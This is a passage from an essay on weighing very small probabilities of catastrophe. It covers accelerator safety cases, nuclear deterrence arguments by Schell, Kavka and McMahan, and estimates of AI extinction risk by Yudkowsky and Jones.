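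Kent could not find a calculation that might have produced this figure. A Los Alamos report gave physical reasons why the reaction should not spread and recommended more work, but it contained no probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been a key figure in the theoretical work. Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". As far as Kent knows, Compton never publicly corrected Buck's account, so he probably thought a risk of about this size was tolerable.

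The number is interesting as a limit, though it may be useless as an estimate. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million meant some 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than died in the war on an average day. Someone who counted only people then alive, and believed that the bomb would shorten the war by a day, could have accepted the gamble. If Compton had counted 10^17 future lives, the expected loss would have been 300 billion lives, more than a hundred times the world's population, and no plausible effect on the war could have justified the gamble.

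### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the reported risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possible flaw adds a risk of one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the reported one. The same correction hardly changes a reported risk of 10%, so it matters most for very small probabilities. Uncertainty about a one-in-a-billion figure also tends to raise the estimate, since almost any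 other value would be higher.

Ord and colleagues cite some evidence that flaws are common. One study of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. The argument from exploding stars has about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance that at least one step is wrong. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

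The safety case for RHIC had a flaw too. If a collision had destroyed the Earth long ago, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10^-12 a year, but that upper bound is still a thousand times Kent's more lenient limit. Later work in string theory also weakened Wilczek's reason for dismissing black holes by undermining his assumptions about when they can form.

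By then the debate had moved to CERN's more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which critics feared might produce black holes. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the chance of it killing all 6.5 billion people would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

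CERN's safety case rested on three arguments, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. In a 2008 analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued first that black holes would evaporate. Second, any that did not evaporate would keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would already have created black holes like these that stopped inside the Earth, yet the Earth has survived. Third, if both points were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach but warn that the arguments could still share a mistake in the underlying physics.

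Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of an error in such a figure is far larger than the figure itself. Mangano objected that he could apply Ord's 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw "to everything", as the magazine Reason reported in *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that it should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. A better reply, from the 2017 paper, is that an act such as dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

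The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Most errors in a safety report don't make the experiment any more dangerous. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and a flaw means a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the expected death toll from running the LHC is 6,500. If a flaw means only a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the expected toll is 0.0065. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea which value is right. They conclude only that the safety report should not be the final word, whereas *Reason* attributed to Ord the stronger conclusion that nobody should switch the collider on.

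The problem is worse under Kent's limit of 10^-22 a year. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10^-19. No review of a really new experiment could plausibly justify that much confidence, so the limit would probably rule out any experiment that could conceivably destroy the Earth.

### Nuclear deterrence

Unlike colliders, which offered knowledge in return for a hypothetical danger, nuclear weapons posed a known danger, and governments defended them as protection against other disasters. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war might not cause extinction, but that we should treat the risk as morally equivalent to certainty. He wrote that although the probability may be only a fraction, the stake is "humanly speaking" infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity.

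A government can't choose between policies by treating extinction as an infinite loss, because every policy leaves some chance of extinction. Even if the United States had given up its nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have kept its own, other countries might have built some, and a later American government might have rearmed in a crisis. Deterrence, disarmament and starting a war would all have had an infinite expected loss.

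Schell called extinction an infinite loss only by analogy. A defender could use Schlesinger's rule and choose whichever policy makes extinction least likely, but everything else would then matter only for breaking ties. Under that rule, a limited nuclear war that killed 100 million people would be worth starting if it frightened the survivors into disarming and so lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Schell would surely have rejected that conclusion.

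The philosopher Douglas Lackey avoided this problem by using finite losses. In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), he compared three American policies: nuclear superiority, rough equality with the Soviet Union, and unilateral nuclear disarmament. For each, he considered how likely different disasters were and how bad they would be. He concluded that disarmament had the best expected value, largely because a country without nuclear weapons can't take part in an all-out nuclear exchange. The Soviet Union could still attack, but that would kill far fewer people than an all-out exchange. The method gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how likely the Soviet Union was to attack or blackmail a disarmed America, and no past case was similar enough to show that.

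In 1980, Gregory Kavka proposed the disaster avoidance principle for this kind of ignorance, where we can say which of several disasters is worse or more probable, but not by how much. Under this principle, we should choose the policy with the lowest total chance of disaster. Kavka thought it favoured deterrence, even though deterrence made nuclear war, the worse disaster, more likely. The table illustrates his view with invented probabilities.

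| | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 15% | 16% |

Deterrence is better by Kavka's rule. Disarmament is better by expected value if nuclear war is more than 1.44 times as bad as Soviet domination, since it cuts the chance of war by 9 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 13. Programme M would also be better than Programme E by Kavka's rule, however bad extinction was, because M removes the more probable disaster. This is a serious drawback of a rule designed to avoid precise numbers, since we may be sure that extinction is much worse without knowing exactly how much worse.

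In the 1986 essay *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan also doubted that the rule supports deterrence. Kavka had assumed that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament (10% against 15% in the table). But if the chance of domination under deterrence were 7% instead of 2%, the assumption would still be true and deterrence would have the higher total, 17%. Someone who can only rank the probabilities may therefore be unable to tell which total is lower. Kavka accepted that if war under deterrence was very likely, avoiding every disaster mattered less than avoiding the worst one.

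McMahan argued that American disarmament would greatly reduce the chance of nuclear war, and would not raise the chance of Soviet domination by significantly more than that. Since nuclear war would be much worse than domination, he concluded that disarmament was better than the deterrence policy of the time. He did not claim that it was the best policy, and thought a minimal arsenal might be better still. He also saw that the worse nuclear war is relative to domination, the more added risk of domination we should accept to avoid it. If war is 1,000 times as bad, cutting its chance by one percentage point is worth raising the chance of domination by up to 1,000 points, and no policy could raise it by more than 100. So with a high enough ratio, his argument did not require the two changes in probability to be similar in size.

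The high ratio came from future generations. Some supporters of deterrence said that our descendants would lose nothing if a war prevented them from existing, whereas Soviet domination would harm them. McMahan replied, following Parfit, that domination would change who met, who married and when they had children, so after a few generations no one alive would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off either. The reason to spare them from it must therefore be impersonal, and impersonally it matters more that future people exist than that they escape a regime that would probably not last forever.

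This is a good answer to anyone who wants to count future people's freedom but not their existence. It doesn't answer someone who counts neither, for whom the case has to be based on the people already alive. McMahan also saw a problem with considering only the number of future lives. Failing to settle a second planet might prevent as many lives as extinction on this one, yet extinction seems far worse. He attributed the difference to extinction's effects on human culture and on the meaning of present lives. On his account, part of the harm of extinction does not grow with the number of people who would have lived.

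McMahan wrote the essay in the spring of 1983, when most scientists thought that a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. The research on nuclear winter behind Sagan's calculation appeared later that year, and McMahan added a note saying that it strengthened his case. It also strengthened the case for deterrence with a smaller arsenal, which could still deter an attack but would be much less likely to end humanity if deterrence failed.

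### Artificial intelligence

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should give preventing extinction by AI priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large AI training runs. He expected advanced AI to kill everyone if companies built it under anything like current conditions, and someone who shares that belief can agree with his ranking without counting future generations. Many readers thought he was calling for nuclear strikes, which he denied. A stronger objection is that the ranking alone doesn't justify the policy, which also depends on how much it would reduce the danger from AI and how much it would raise the chance of a war that could itself end in extinction. Another common objection is that such arguments are Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities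 of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", which is a fair answer to that objection but doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

Charles Jones reached a less drastic conclusion in his 2025 working paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American estimates of the value of a life are around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of national income per head. If the risk is spread over 20 years, removing it could justify spending 5% of national income a year. In most of the scenarios Jones models, the best level of spending is at least 1%, even when future generations count for nothing. The result depends on how much of the risk the spending removes. If it removed only a tenth of a 1% risk, the same arithmetic would justify about 0.5% of national income a year.
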